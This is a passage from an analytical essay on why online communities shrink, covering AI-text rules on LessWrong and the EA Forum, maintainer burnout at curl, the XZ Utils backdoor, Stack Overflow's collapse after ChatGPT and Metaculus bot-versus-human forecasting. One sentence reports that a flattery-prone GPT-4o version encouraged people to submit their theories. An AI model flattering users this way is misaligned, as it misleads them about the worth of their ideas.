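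The rules included a rough guideline that authors spend at least one minute for every 50 words. For a 2,000-word post, that is 40 minutes, or five minutes of the author's time for each minute of a reader's. This restores some of the effort that posting used to take, but the ratio is still well below the 30 minutes per reader minute in the example above. Moderators can't see how long an author spent, so in practice they judged by style. One of them said in the same discussion that telling AI prose from human prose had become much harder in the past month or two and would probably become impossible before long.

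Besides protecting readers' time, the rules help readers learn what other people believe. When people write in their own words, readers can see what they think and ask them why. If a model wrote the sentence, the author may never have held the view it expresses. Several of LessWrong's moderators and users call this the loss of "testimony". It would matter even if AI prose were excellent, because readers can get a model's opinion without a forum.

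### The flood of 2025

Rejections on LessWrong jumped in March 2025, which Lightcone Infrastructure attributed to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that was especially prone to flattery. Praise from the model would have encouraged people to submit their theories. This is plausible, and moderators did receive submissions from people who believed they had reached a great insight with a chatbot. But LessWrong also introduced its AI rules that month, which would have increased rejections even if submissions had not changed.

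The new moderation tools cut processing time by about 40%, but that may not have offset the tripling of new content that year. If they saved that much on every item, moderators would still have had 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 times as much work, which could affect whether they burn out.

LessWrong's audience grew in 2025 even as the site refused more submissions than before. Almost twice as many people visited as in 2024, and sessions and page views rose by about 65%. Defenders of strict standards can fairly cite this growth, but public interest in AI was rising anyway, and Lightcone estimated that chatbots were sending hundreds or thousands of people to the site every day. The figures also don't show whether good authors stay, which is what the argument is about.

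The clearest improvement that year came from recruiting authors. In November, 41 writers paid to join Inkhaven, a month-long programme at Lightcone's campus in Berkeley where they had to publish something every day. They wrote 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month. Their posts averaged 50 karma, against 27.8 for the rest, and took 11 of the top 20 places, so an Inkhaven post was about three times as likely as any other to reach the top 20. One user found the front page "corporate" before Inkhaven and much livelier afterwards. The writers had been selected and had an audience of friends, so their karma may overstate how good their posts were. Still, a forum needs people to write good posts as well as moderators to refuse weak ones.

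In March 2026 LessWrong replaced its AI rules and said it had enforced the old ones fairly consistently on new users but "very inconsistently" on existing ones. Authors now have to put AI-written text in a marked block that names the model. This includes human writing that a model has substantially rewritten, and AI drafts that a human has edited. It doesn't include human writing that a model has only lightly edited, or facts and arguments that someone found with AI help and then wrote up in their own words. Software rejects any post whose text outside these blocks scores too high on an AI detector. The team lowered the threshold for rejection and extended the check to established authors.

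The revision could have driven away the kind of author the site exists to protect. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher whose posts there are widely read, dictates a draft, has a model tidy it up, and then edits the result. He read the rules as requiring an AI label on several of these posts, and said he would have ignored such a rule or published on a personal blog instead. The moderators replied that his posts were fine and that the detector had scored them at zero. The rules were therefore stricter as written than as applied, and an author who followed them as written would have been worse off than Nanda.

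Another author who worked in much the same way had a different experience. He objected that he was two-thirds of the way through a long series and would be very sad if he had to mark all of it as AI-written. Later he reported that the tidied transcripts were nearly useless to anyone but himself, and he rewrote almost every sentence by hand. This is only one case, but it is consistent with Habryka's claim in the discussion that people, including many with high karma, are surprisingly bad at judging whether AI-assisted text really expresses what they think.

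### The EA Forum labels posts instead of refusing them

The EA Forum has been more permissive. By 2020 it hid new users' posts until a moderator had reviewed the account (EA Forum, *Forum update new features December 2020*, 2020), but this was to stop spam rather than to judge quality.

The EA Forum (2026) chose what it called a "liberal" option for AI-written text, between banning it and leaving everything to votes. At first, authors had to disclose AI use themselves. This worked badly because people who had only used AI for research added needless warnings, while others posted AI text under a note claiming they had edited it heavily. Since July 2026 the site has scored each post with Pangram, a commercial detector, and used the scores to label posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators set the thresholds so that posts with a little AI text would often go unlabelled.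 They can also move a poor post off the front page, but readers decide whether to read it.

Later in 2026 a daily reader complained that brand-new accounts were filling the list of all posts with long, vague pieces, perhaps 15 to 20 a day, and that even reading the titles was tiring enough to make leaving attractive. The labels appeared on the posts but not in the list, so this reader had to open a post to find out whether to skip it. On Wikipedia, strict rules had seemed unkind to newcomers, but this reader wanted stricter rules partly for the newcomers' sake, because the few who had written something themselves were hard to find among the rest.

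The person who had led the Forum for about two years reached a similar conclusion when she left in 2026. She was convinced that the Forum should adopt LessWrong's system of rejecting posts and displaying the rejected ones separately. She expected this to reduce the number of people posting in the short term and didn't know what it would do in the long term, but she preferred a smaller, healthier forum to a larger one that resembled the rest of the internet. She no longer trusted the community to correct itself. Quarrels produced the most activity and the worst comment sections, so a team that measured success by activity would have the wrong incentives. She thought most of the Forum's value came from a small group of strong contributors who steadily produced good writing.

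That is nearly Yudkowsky's argument, and it comes from someone who had seen the lenient approach firsthand and had no obvious reason to flatter a neighbouring site. But it is still a personal judgment, as are the comments from the reader who felt like leaving and from a LessWrong user who said in 2023 that he would comment more if the site raised its standards. A record of which good authors left, and how many weak posts they had seen beforehand, would be much stronger evidence.

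### Why comparing the two forums doesn't settle it

The strict site grew, while the lenient one fell from 5,509 monthly users in November 2022 to 3,561 in November 2024, a drop of 35%. The two sites are similar, but comparing them is not the same as running an experiment.

However, November 2022 is a misleading starting point because some of the fall was the end of a burst of activity on the Forum. The burst came from the scandal over that month's collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the effective altruism movement's biggest donors.

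The scandal also hurt the movement. Applications to its main conferences fell 42%, from 5,988 in 2022 to 3,460 in 2024, probably not because of bad posts on a website. One reader took the drop as a sign that the whole movement had lost momentum. The Forum's lead thought it was more complicated, because the conference team had deliberately spent less when money became scarce and, as far as she knew, traffic to the movement's best-known careers site had not fallen. Moderation plays little part in either explanation.

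The timing doesn't fit AI-written text either. The Forum's usage fell before such posts became a serious problem and, by the lead's account, stopped falling in 2025, before the labels existed. More people wanted to read about AI every year, which helped LessWrong more than the EA Forum, because the EA Forum covers a wider range of subjects. Changes in funding and staff also affected the two sites differently, so the comparison would look much the same whether strict moderation helped, did nothing, or did some harm.

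LessWrong could run a much better test by taking first posts that its moderators find borderline, publishing a random half, and counting how many authors in each half are still active six months later. That would measure how many newcomers the site loses by refusing their posts. The benefit of strict standards to veterans is harder to measure because they all see the same site, but LessWrong could vary how many weak posts appear on each reader's front page.

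### Good authors refused by mistake

LessWrong's moderators say that they make mistakes and often disagree. One of them would turn away all fiction by new users, because a few paragraphs aren't enough to judge it, while another was more open to it. They can also be too lenient. They prominently featured a post about solar storms that had been researched with AI help, and a commenter later reported an expert's opinion that most of its plasma physics was wrong. The moderator who had defended the choice then said he was less sure of it.

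The detector also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged just 1% of human-written posts, it could cause about seven wrongful rejections in a month as busy as November 2025. On the EA Forum, the same mistake adds an unfair label but leaves the post up. Both sites let authors appeal, though an established author is more likely to do so than a newcomer whose essay has just been flagged as AI-written.

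Non-native speakers have a stronger complaint. One wrote to LessWrong that the ideas in his or her posts were entirely original, but that avoiding grammar mistakes required a model's help, and there was no way to guarantee that the result wouldn't look like AI. Someone else asked about people with mental disabilities. The moderators said they made no exceptions. They would have to investigate every claim, they were already spending too much time on submissions, and the reason for using AI didn't make the text any better to read. At worst, they argued, non-native speakers were back where they had been before language models existed. (Another non-native speaker disagreed with the complaint altogether and suggested risking a few errors or asking a friend to read the draft.)

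The moderators' practical point is hard to answer, but "back where they had been" isn't quite right, because before language models a moderator had no reason to suspect that stiff, formulaic English was machine-made. The 2026 rules help by allowing light editing. The EA Forum goes further by recommending AI for correcting grammar and letting non-native speakers have a model redraft a whole post if they add a note.

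Busy people object for a similar reason. An EA Forum member of about six years, who worked more than 60 hours a week, said they often had to choose between working an idea out with a chatbot and not posting it, and felt increasingly alienated by readers who condemned such posts without reading them. Others replied that someone with an interesting idea and no time should post it in a few sentences, since anyone who wants a longer version can ask a model for it. This seems right for a simple idea but less convincing for an argument that needs its details. Some of the people a forum would lose this way also know things its full-time writers don't.

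### Critics refused along with the noise

The most serious objection to strict standards is that they make a forum insular. LessWrong refuses posts that ignore earlier discussion or lack what it considers the basics of rational thinking, and insiders judge which posts do. The site's core readings run to more than half a million words, which takes about 33 hours to read at 250 words a minute. An outside expert who thinks the site's main assumptions about AI are mistaken has little reason to read all of that before posting.

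In 2023 the moderators acknowledged that there was something suspect about rejecting criticism, and that groupthink was an obvious danger. They tried to distinguish challenges to basic assumptions, which they wanted, from objections the site had already discussed for hundreds of hours, such as the suggestion that people could simply unplug a dangerous AI. The distinction is sensible, but a moderator with a few minutes has to decide whether an unfamiliar argument is a new challenge or an old one in different words, and people tend to find arguments against their own views more familiar and less impressive than they are.

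Critics who get past the first check can still be banned. Authors on LessWrong can ban people from commenting on their posts, a power that the relaunch team had offered to attract good writers. In 2023 one user pointed out that a writer who proposed discussion rules for the site had banned an unusual number of critics from commenting on the proposal. The moderators agreed that if they ever made such rules official, everyone should be able to comment on them. In 2025 Habryka banned the same user. By his estimate, he had spent a hundred hours almost every year for seven years trying to teach the user to be a good commenter. The user replied that he had nothing to learn, because he understood the moderators' rules and disagreed with them. The dispute shows that even a patient moderator can easily come to see disagreement as a failure to understand.

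Yudkowsky advised people to leave forums with bad moderators, arguing that a community whose moderators are truly abusive is probably not worth saving. *Discourse Norms*, a later post that rejects his advice, argues that leaving works for a private club but that moderators of a civic or public space must meet a higher standard. LessWrong is privately run, but Eli Rose, the grantmaker, called it and the AI Alignment Forum the main place on the public internet for detailed discussion of AI safety research agendas. Unlike someone who leaves a small hobby forum and can find another, a critic who leaves LessWrong loses much of the audience that most needs to hear the criticism.

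Outside experts could test the charge of insularity using the public list of rejected posts. They would rate a sample of rejected posts that attack views common on the site, mixed with published posts that attack or support those views, without knowing which ones the moderators had rejected. If the rejected posts scored about as well as the published posts that support those views, the moderators would be filtering out dissent. If the rejected posts scored far worse, the charge would be much weaker, at least as it applies to the first check.

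## The view that the weak point is a small, overworked core

The third explanation for why communities shrink is that the few people who moderate, review and fix things wear out. A project can fail this way even with thousands of members and plenty of newcomers. On most volunteer projects, only a few people apply the screening rules, so stricter standards could make the problem worse if they give those same people more to check.

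When someone who does upkeep leaves, their work passes to the people who remain. If a forum loses a moderator, the other moderators have to read the submissions that keep coming, whereas if it loses an author, it loses only that author's posts. Suppose six people share 120 hours of upkeep a month, or 20 hours each. After one leaves, the rest do 24 hours each. After two more leave, the last three do 40 hours each, so every exit makes the next one more likely. The earlier formula for the size of a core omits this effect, so it understates how fast an overloaded core can collapse.

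### Counting the people a project depends on

One way to measure this dependence is by the share of output that comes from the most active contributors. This share is easy to calculate but can mislead, as LessWrong's figures for November 2025 show.

The Inkhaven writers produced 28% of LessWrong's posts that month, though most of the 41 residents published on Substack instead. *Metric haven quick stats on how Inkhaven impacted LessWrong* attributes the rise in posts to 21 people involved in the residency, including coaches, and to three other members who copied them. If the 21 wrote all 212 of the residency's posts, they averaged about ten each. Some of them worked for LessWrong, whose team wrote 21% of the residency's words on the site.

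The forum could do without the residency's 21 writers, even though they wrote more than a quarter of its posts. The residency raised the number of posts from 477 to 749, and without its 212 posts the forum would still have had more than before. The median karma of everyone else's posts fell from 16 to 13, perhaps because readers had too much to get through. One reader was "extremely glad" when the volume fell again.

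The other measure is the number of people whose exit would halt the work. Programmers call it the truck factor, after the number of developers a truck would have to hit. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) estimates it from the history of changes to a program. The method identifies each file's main authors, then removes developers one at a time, starting with the main author of the most files, until more than half the files have no main author left. Of 133 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, 65% had a truck factor of one or two. The method doesn't account for how quickly someone else could learn the code, so a low truck factor shows that a project is vulnerable to departures but doesn't predict that it will fail.

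The two measures can give very different pictures of the same project. Programmers all over the world use curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet. More than 200 people contributed code to it in the first eleven months of 2026, a record, though only 14 of them had ten or more changes accepted, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week*, November 21. The number of contributors alone would suggest that curl is healthier than ever, but only six people handle reports of security flaws, including Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project. Membership of that team is unpaid (Stenberg, 2026, *The 2026 curl team*).

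### How upkeep wears people out

Psychologists usually explain burnout by comparing a job's demands with the worker's resources for meeting them, such as help from colleagues, control over their time, and recognition. In *The Job Demands-Resources Model of Burnout*, Demerouti, Bakker and colleagues (2001) argued that heavy demands lead to exhaustion, while a lack of resources leads people to withdraw from the work. Someone with a heavy load may be tired but committed if they have good support, but is likely to become both exhausted and cynical if they have none.

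*Burnout and Connectedness among Australian Volunteers* (Lewig, Xanthopoulou and colleagues, 2007) tested the model with a survey. Volunteers who faced more demands tended to report more burnout and poorer health, while those with more resources tended to feel more connected and more determined to continue. The survey can't rule out that burnt-out people simply notice their demands more.

Online upkeep is open-ended work that gets little recognition. No contract limits the hours, and the workload depends on how many strangers submit something that week. Good upkeep is hard to see, so readers thank the author of a good post but hardly ever the moderator who kept bad ones off the page. People write to moderators mainly when they think a decision was wrong.

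Surveys suggest that many open-source maintainers, the people who review and release a project's code, are close to leaving. Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers on behalf of business customers, surveyed nearly 300 of them in 2023, and 58% had quit a project or considered quitting. In its 2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers, 60% were unpaid. Tidelift had a commercial reason to publicise these results, and unhappy maintainers may have been keener to answer, but those who had left open source probably never saw the questions. Having considered quitting is also weak evidence that someone is close to leaving, since many people in paid jobs would say the same.

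The 2024 attack on XZ Utils shows what can happen when a project depends on one tired person. XZ Utils is a set of file-compression tools included in most versions of Linux, and for years Lasse Collin maintained it almost alone. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful changes. The following spring, other accounts, which investigators now think were fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to add another maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health issues had limited his ability to care about the project, and that it was an unpaid hobby. Jia Tan gradually took over much of the work, including releases.

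In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a back door that would have let its owner run commands on affected computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it a month later because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. Most Linux users had not yet received the new version.

Collin accepted help, as anyone worried about burnout would have advised. The attacker had made the work less pleasant and then offered relief from it. Several maintainers would have been harder to fool, since one who wasn't exhausted could have checked the newcomer's changes. The case also makes sharing the work harder, because maintainers now have to vet the people who offer to help.

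### Cheap to submit, slow to check

The flood of AI-written submissions that reached LessWrong has also hit the volunteers who screen scientific papers.

Preprint servers publish papers before peer review, after moderators have checked that they are genuine research. At engrXiv, a server for engineering, submissions rose from about 60 a month to nearly 200, and its managers listed volunteer burnout among the consequences. They decided to check suspicious papers more closely and to ask some authors without an institution to prove who they were. They expected this to delay everyone and to catch some legitimate work, so submissions that take little effort to produce also burden honest authors.

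SocArXiv, a server for social science papers, stopped accepting most papers about AI models for about three months from November 2025, partly to give its moderators a rest. Its director, Philip Cohen, then announced a policy meant to reduce their burden without handing decisions to software. The moderators insisted on human judgment and didn't want a technological arms race with people who submit machine-written papers. How much they have to read therefore depends on how well the policy deters submissions.

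Stenberg has published detailed records of the same pressure at curl. Stenberg (2025) reported in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that the project received three or four security reports a week in September 2025. Assessing each one took from hours to several days and usually involved several of the team's seven members. Most reports described no real security problem.

Some reporters sent in a chatbot's account of a crash that had never happened, in a function that didn't exist. In his slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg mentioned the burnout that comes from saying "This isn't real" many times a day. The project paid rewards for genuine flaws, which gave people a reason to send in reports on the chance of being paid. Stenberg asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reported that they stopped admitting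 it after three or four reports. He also tried bans, which people could evade by opening a new account, and public shaming, which helped only a little. In January 2026 curl ended the rewards.

Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that the false reports had almost disappeared by spring, but the workload got worse. People were now using better models to find real faults. A good report takes longer to assess than an obviously bad one, and curl was getting more than one a day, twice the 2025 rate. Simon Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quoted Stenberg's remark that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time in his life. On one public holiday in May, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Daniel's week*, May 18, that this would have been two months' worth two years earlier.

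The maintainers responded by refusing all security reports throughout July, which Stenberg called possibly the project's best decision in a long while (*What the bliss taught us*, 2026). They feared a surge when they reopened, but only seven reports came in the first week (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, August 8, 2026). If every July report had just been delayed, there would have been thirty or more. Some of the people who would have reported something in July evidently didn't come back at once, so the amount of work depends partly on whether the maintainers are accepting reports.

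The relief was short. In October about ten new reports a day arrived for several days in a row, roughly twenty times the rate of a year earlier. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that all the key maintainers felt strained and overloaded. The project began handling its less serious flaws in public so that outsiders could help assess and fix them. It also limited each contributor to two proposed code changes at a time, because more people were submitting AI-assisted changes that they didn't seem to understand.

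In November a single email from Anthropic listed 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The curl project had signed up for these automated scans, so the email wasn't an imposition. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the results:

| What the maintainers decided | Reports |
|---|---|
| A real vulnerability, of low severity | 5 |
| An ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

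The fix proposed in the last of these would have created the weakness described in the report. Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing, a better record than most human reporters have. If each report took four hours to handle, a modest guess given Stenberg's range of hours to days, the email took up 180 hours, or 30 for each of the six people on the team. It also listed 23 ordinary bugs that nobody had looked at two weeks later. Another 25 findings arrived in early December, and the maintainers put them off until after their next release.

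Stenberg has to deal with every true report, because ignoring a flaw leaves curl's users exposed to it, whereas LessWrong's moderators can refuse a dull essay without harming anyone except perhaps its author. If curl declines to list even a trivial flaw in the public register of vulnerabilities, someone else can appeal and get it listed. So although better AI solved the problem of false reports, it left the maintainers with more work that they felt obliged to do.

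It is harder to say whether curl is typical. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to find flaws in important software, and it keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports to open-source projects. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites a count by the security company VulnCheck, which found that after seven months maintainers had fixed 217 of these flaws and had 4,866 more to deal with. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings since September, but just 15 fixes.

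VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, and its count has critics. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared the count with Anthropic's own dashboard and found that some of the criticism was sound and some rested on a misreading. On 30 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave Anthropic's figures as 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, 629 of them patched. The total is close to VulnCheck's 5,083, but the fixed share is 12%, compared with 4% in VulnCheck's count. Either maintainers fixed several hundred flaws in November or the two counts define a fix differently.

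A low share of fixes doesn't prove that the maintainers are overwhelmed. Many of the flaws may be as minor as those in curl, and a sensible maintainer would leave minor flaws for later. But someone still has to read each report to decide whether it can wait.

### The people who write questions and settle outcomes

The nearest equivalents to maintainers on a forecasting platform are the people who write questions and the people who judge the outcomes. Ideas for questions are plentiful. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten suggested every question in a 2026 Metaculus contest, according to *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, and GJOpen's forecasters propose topics in an open thread, *What forecasting questions should we ask?* (2026).

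Turning an idea into a usable question takes much more work. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* recommends questions whose answers could affect an important decision, that resolve soon enough to teach forecasters something, and that a generalist can attempt without first doing a report's worth of research. The wording matters too, as it did with fusion "ignition". One reader's probability for a contest question about an AI-made song ranged from about 5% to 80%, depending on what counted as made by AI. The question writer has to anticipate such ambiguities, and whoever settles the question has to handle any the writer missed.

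Delays in the core's work can hold up everyone else. One forecaster's departure makes little difference in a large crowd, but if the only person resolving fifty questions leaves, everyone who answered them has to wait for a score. A platform can limit its staff's workload by opening fewer questions, but it can't easily abandon those already open, so writing many questions in one year creates more work for resolvers later.

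Forums depend on regular commenters as well as moderators, but only the moderators appear on a list. Nobody appoints commenters like the one who passed on an expert's doubts about LessWrong's post on solar storms, and nobody finds replacements when they stop. The share of comments that catch mistakes may fall while the total number holds steady, so counting comments alone would not reveal the decline.

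Some forecasts suggest that a forum's veterans are more likely to stay active than this view implies. In Metaculus' *How many of the top 50 Effective Altruism Forum users by karma* (2021), forecasters predicted how many of the EA Forum's 50 highest-ranked users of June 2021 would be active in 2026. The crowd forecast was 39.3 in March 2025, from only 13 forecasters, and 41.1 by November, from 45. The November figure is shown beside a related question, Charles's *How many people will take the EA survey in 2025?* (2021).

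If 41 of 50 remained after four and a half years, the exit rate would be about 0.4% a month. At the 4% in the earlier example, only five or six would be left. These numbers are based on what forecasters expected, not on a count of the veterans who stayed. Even an accurate count would be weak evidence about burnout if one comment a year counted as active. The question also selects people whose writing earned karma, and moderators and other maintainers may have earned very little.

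### Can others take over the work?

A common reply is that some turnover is good for a community. Long-serving members can become attached to rules that keep newcomers out, as happened on Wikipedia, and maintainers who never leave also never hand over what they know. On this argument, a departure is dangerous only if nobody is ready to take over.

*On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) measured how often new developers take over after a project loses its core. Of 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, 16% had at some point lost all the developers counted in their truck factor. New core developers rescued 41% of those, and the rest did not survive. These were popular projects with many users who had a reason to help, so a small forecasting site might find fewer volunteers.

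The pressure on curl has brought in helpers. Five of the 14 people with ten or more accepted changes by late November were newcomers that year. Publishing the minor flaws gave people something to work on, and AI tools gave many of them the confidence to try. But the helpers also add work at first. Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week*, December 5, was pleased to have them but was spending more of his time reviewing and merging their changes. If a newcomer's changes take an hour to review and save half an hour, the core loses time until the reviews get shorter or the changes save more. The team that assesses security reports shrank from seven people in September 2025 to six in October 2026, when one member had just stepped down.

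The other reply is that paid staff can do the upkeep instead of volunteers. Employees moderate LessWrong and resolve questions on Metaculus, and their working hours are limited, at least nominally. Pay is also a resource that volunteers lack, and it makes hiring a replacement easier when someone leaves.

The EA Forum's experience suggests that a paid team can be fairly small. Its former lead writes in *Moving on from the EA Forum* that the team shrank from the equivalent of about five full-time staff before the cuts of 2025 to about two afterwards, yet the decline in the Forum's use stopped that year. She put the team's size in 2026 at a little over one and a half full-time equivalents. She had also been surprised by how little the larger team's technical work had increased engagement. But usage is a poor measure of upkeep, because upkeep can get worse for some time before people leave. The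 complaints about long, vague posts from new accounts came in 2026, after the cuts, though AI would have made such posts more common regardless of the team's size.

Paid staff can be overworked too. Eli Rose, the grantmaker, noted in comments that Lightcone Infrastructure republished that its head had described the organisation as having little slack, with staff taking large pay cuts. Oliver Habryka still spends about two hours a day reading LessWrong. (Strain among people employed in AI safety research may have other causes, such as insecure contracts.)

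An employer can also stop paying maintainers. The chip designer Arm has long employed many of the people who maintain Mbed TLS, a widely used encryption library. In October 2026 the project announced that its existing maintainers would stop work on it in April 2027. In *Daniel's week*, October 16, Stenberg (2026) thought it unlikely that a new team with the necessary skills would appear by then, and said that curl might have to drop support for Mbed TLS in summer 2027.

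## The view that AI and paid work are replacing volunteers

The fourth explanation for why communities shrink is that volunteers have better options. Someone with a programming question can ask a chatbot, and a good forecaster can bet on a real-money market or get a paid job. If that is why people leave, friendlier moderators, stricter rules and more rest for core volunteers will not bring them back.

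In the formula for the size of a core, AI would mainly reduce the number of newcomers, while paid work would mainly make experienced people leave at a higher rate. There is good evidence that AI has drawn people away from one very large site, but the evidence that paid work has drawn volunteers away is much weaker.

### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow is a site where programmers post questions and volunteers answer them. In the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000. They had been falling since 2016, but at the earlier pace a drop that size would have taken almost three years.

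Something else could have driven people away that winter, such as layoffs in the technology industry. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) checks this by comparing Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT was less able to replace. The Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault serve programmers in countries where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, so people there needed a workaround to use it. The other two sites, Mathematics and MathOverflow, cover university and research mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT handled poorly at the time.

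The researchers subtracted the change on these four sites from the change on Stack Overflow. Over the six months, Stack Overflow's posts fell by an average of 15% relative to the other sites, and by the end of April 2023 the gap had grown to about 25%. They consider 25% a lower bound, because some people on the comparison sites were using ChatGPT too. Questions alone fell by an average of 10%, which chance could more easily explain, so answers probably fell more than questions did.

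The Russian site is an imperfect comparison because the invasion of Ukraine disrupted it in 2022. But if the war reduced posting there, the method would understate ChatGPT's effect. The result also held when the researchers allowed each site its own trend. Widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript, on which the model had the most training data, tended to lose more posts than niche ones, which also suggests that ChatGPT contributed to the decline.

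The comparison stops in May 2023, because better models soon became available in Russia and China and improved at mathematics. Stack Overflow kept shrinking. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these counts from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
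| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

That is a fall of 99% in under four years. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives lower figures for some months, such as 1,076 for June 2026 compared with Cornelißen's 1,705, but shows the same trend. Neither count measures how many people still read the site's 24 million old questions.

Nobody has a comparison group for the later years, so ChatGPT's share of the 99% is unknown, but it is hard to think of another cause that large. In the site's surveys, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

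Poor treatment of newcomers may still have contributed. PPC Land cites research that found 49% of 968 posts by new users were closed, ignored or given negative scores without explanation. The site had this reputation for years while still receiving more than a million questions annually, perhaps because people had nowhere better to ask until chatbots arrived. Kinder treatment might have kept some of them in 2015, but it can't easily keep people who can now get a decent answer from a chatbot in five seconds.

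### Which questions and which people went

The loss of questions to chatbots might not matter much if they had taken only the easy ones. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to sort a sample of 54,600 questions about Python by difficulty. Over the three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of basic questions fell from about a third to 7%, while the share of advanced ones rose from roughly 15% to 54%. Easy questions disappeared fastest on topics with plenty of existing material. In the company's defence, a senior Stack Overflow executive said that 64% of surveyed developers visit less often for simple questions, but that developers also report bringing harder ones (quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026).

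These are shares of a rapidly shrinking total. If they held for the whole site, it received about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and about 2,200 in December 2025, a fall of 86%. Easy questions fell even faster. Earlier results were more encouraging. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports that, in data ending in 2023, questions combining topics in new ways rose by 3.9% after ChatGPT's release, or about 1,672 a month. That increase is larger than the total number of questions the site now receives each month.

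Researchers disagree about which people left. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that, relative to the comparison sites, first-time posters wrote only 8% fewer posts, while people with one to 100 earlier posts wrote over 20% fewer. Another team, using a different method, found a sharp fall among new users. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a preprint on seven communities in the Stack Exchange network, to which Stack Overflow belongs. In the communities where AI answers questions best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half, while committed regulars barely changed.

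Some of these findings may have the same explanation. If newcomers still arrive with one question but don't come back with a second, the number of first posts will hold up, while posts by people with a little experience and one-year retention will both fall. That is serious for a site that relies on newcomers gradually becoming regulars.

The evidence on veterans is harder to reconcile. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, also found that people who had mainly answered questions wrote fewer answers in the year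 after ChatGPT's release. A regular can count as active while contributing much less than before, which may explain part of the disagreement with the preprint.

Kim and colleagues found the opposite change among people who had mainly asked questions. They asked less and answered more, and their answers became more like GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions. Askers accepted a smaller share of these answers than before. As with forum posts, AI had made answers easier to write but not more welcome.

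Stack Overflow is probably a poor guide to what will happen on alignment forums. Han and colleagues note that Reddit, where people come largely to talk to each other, had no comparable decline, and LessWrong's audience grew in 2025. A programmer who gets a working answer no longer needs the site, but someone who posts an argument usually wants other people to read it and reply. Forecasting platforms look more vulnerable to replacement because their main product is numerical forecasts, which an AI model can also produce.

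### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus has compared AI forecasters with people since 2024, in a series of tournaments it now calls FutureEval. Hobbyists and companies enter bots, programs that search for news, get a probability from one or more language models, and submit it without human help. On some questions, the bots compete with ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their records on the site and how clearly they explained their reasoning.

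In the round from January to April 2026, the Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots had 90 minutes at the end and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions and combined their forecasts into a team forecast, usually by taking the median. It combined the Pros' forecasts in the same way. If Metaculus had picked the bots based on the questions that counted, the team would have included bots that had just been lucky on those questions.

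For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. Suppose the bots give an event 60% and the Pros give it 75%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75) = −22. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = +47. Zero means that the teams did equally well. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the averages for all five comparisons:

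| Round | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it about 1% less.

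The early rounds show why small changes should be interpreted cautiously. Molly and Liptay (2025) reported in *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking* that bots were closing the gap, but the bots then did worse in two consecutive rounds. The format had also changed, as Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in early 2025 (Wilson and Bash). The jump in 2026 is much harder to attribute to chance, because its confidence interval doesn't overlap with the previous one.

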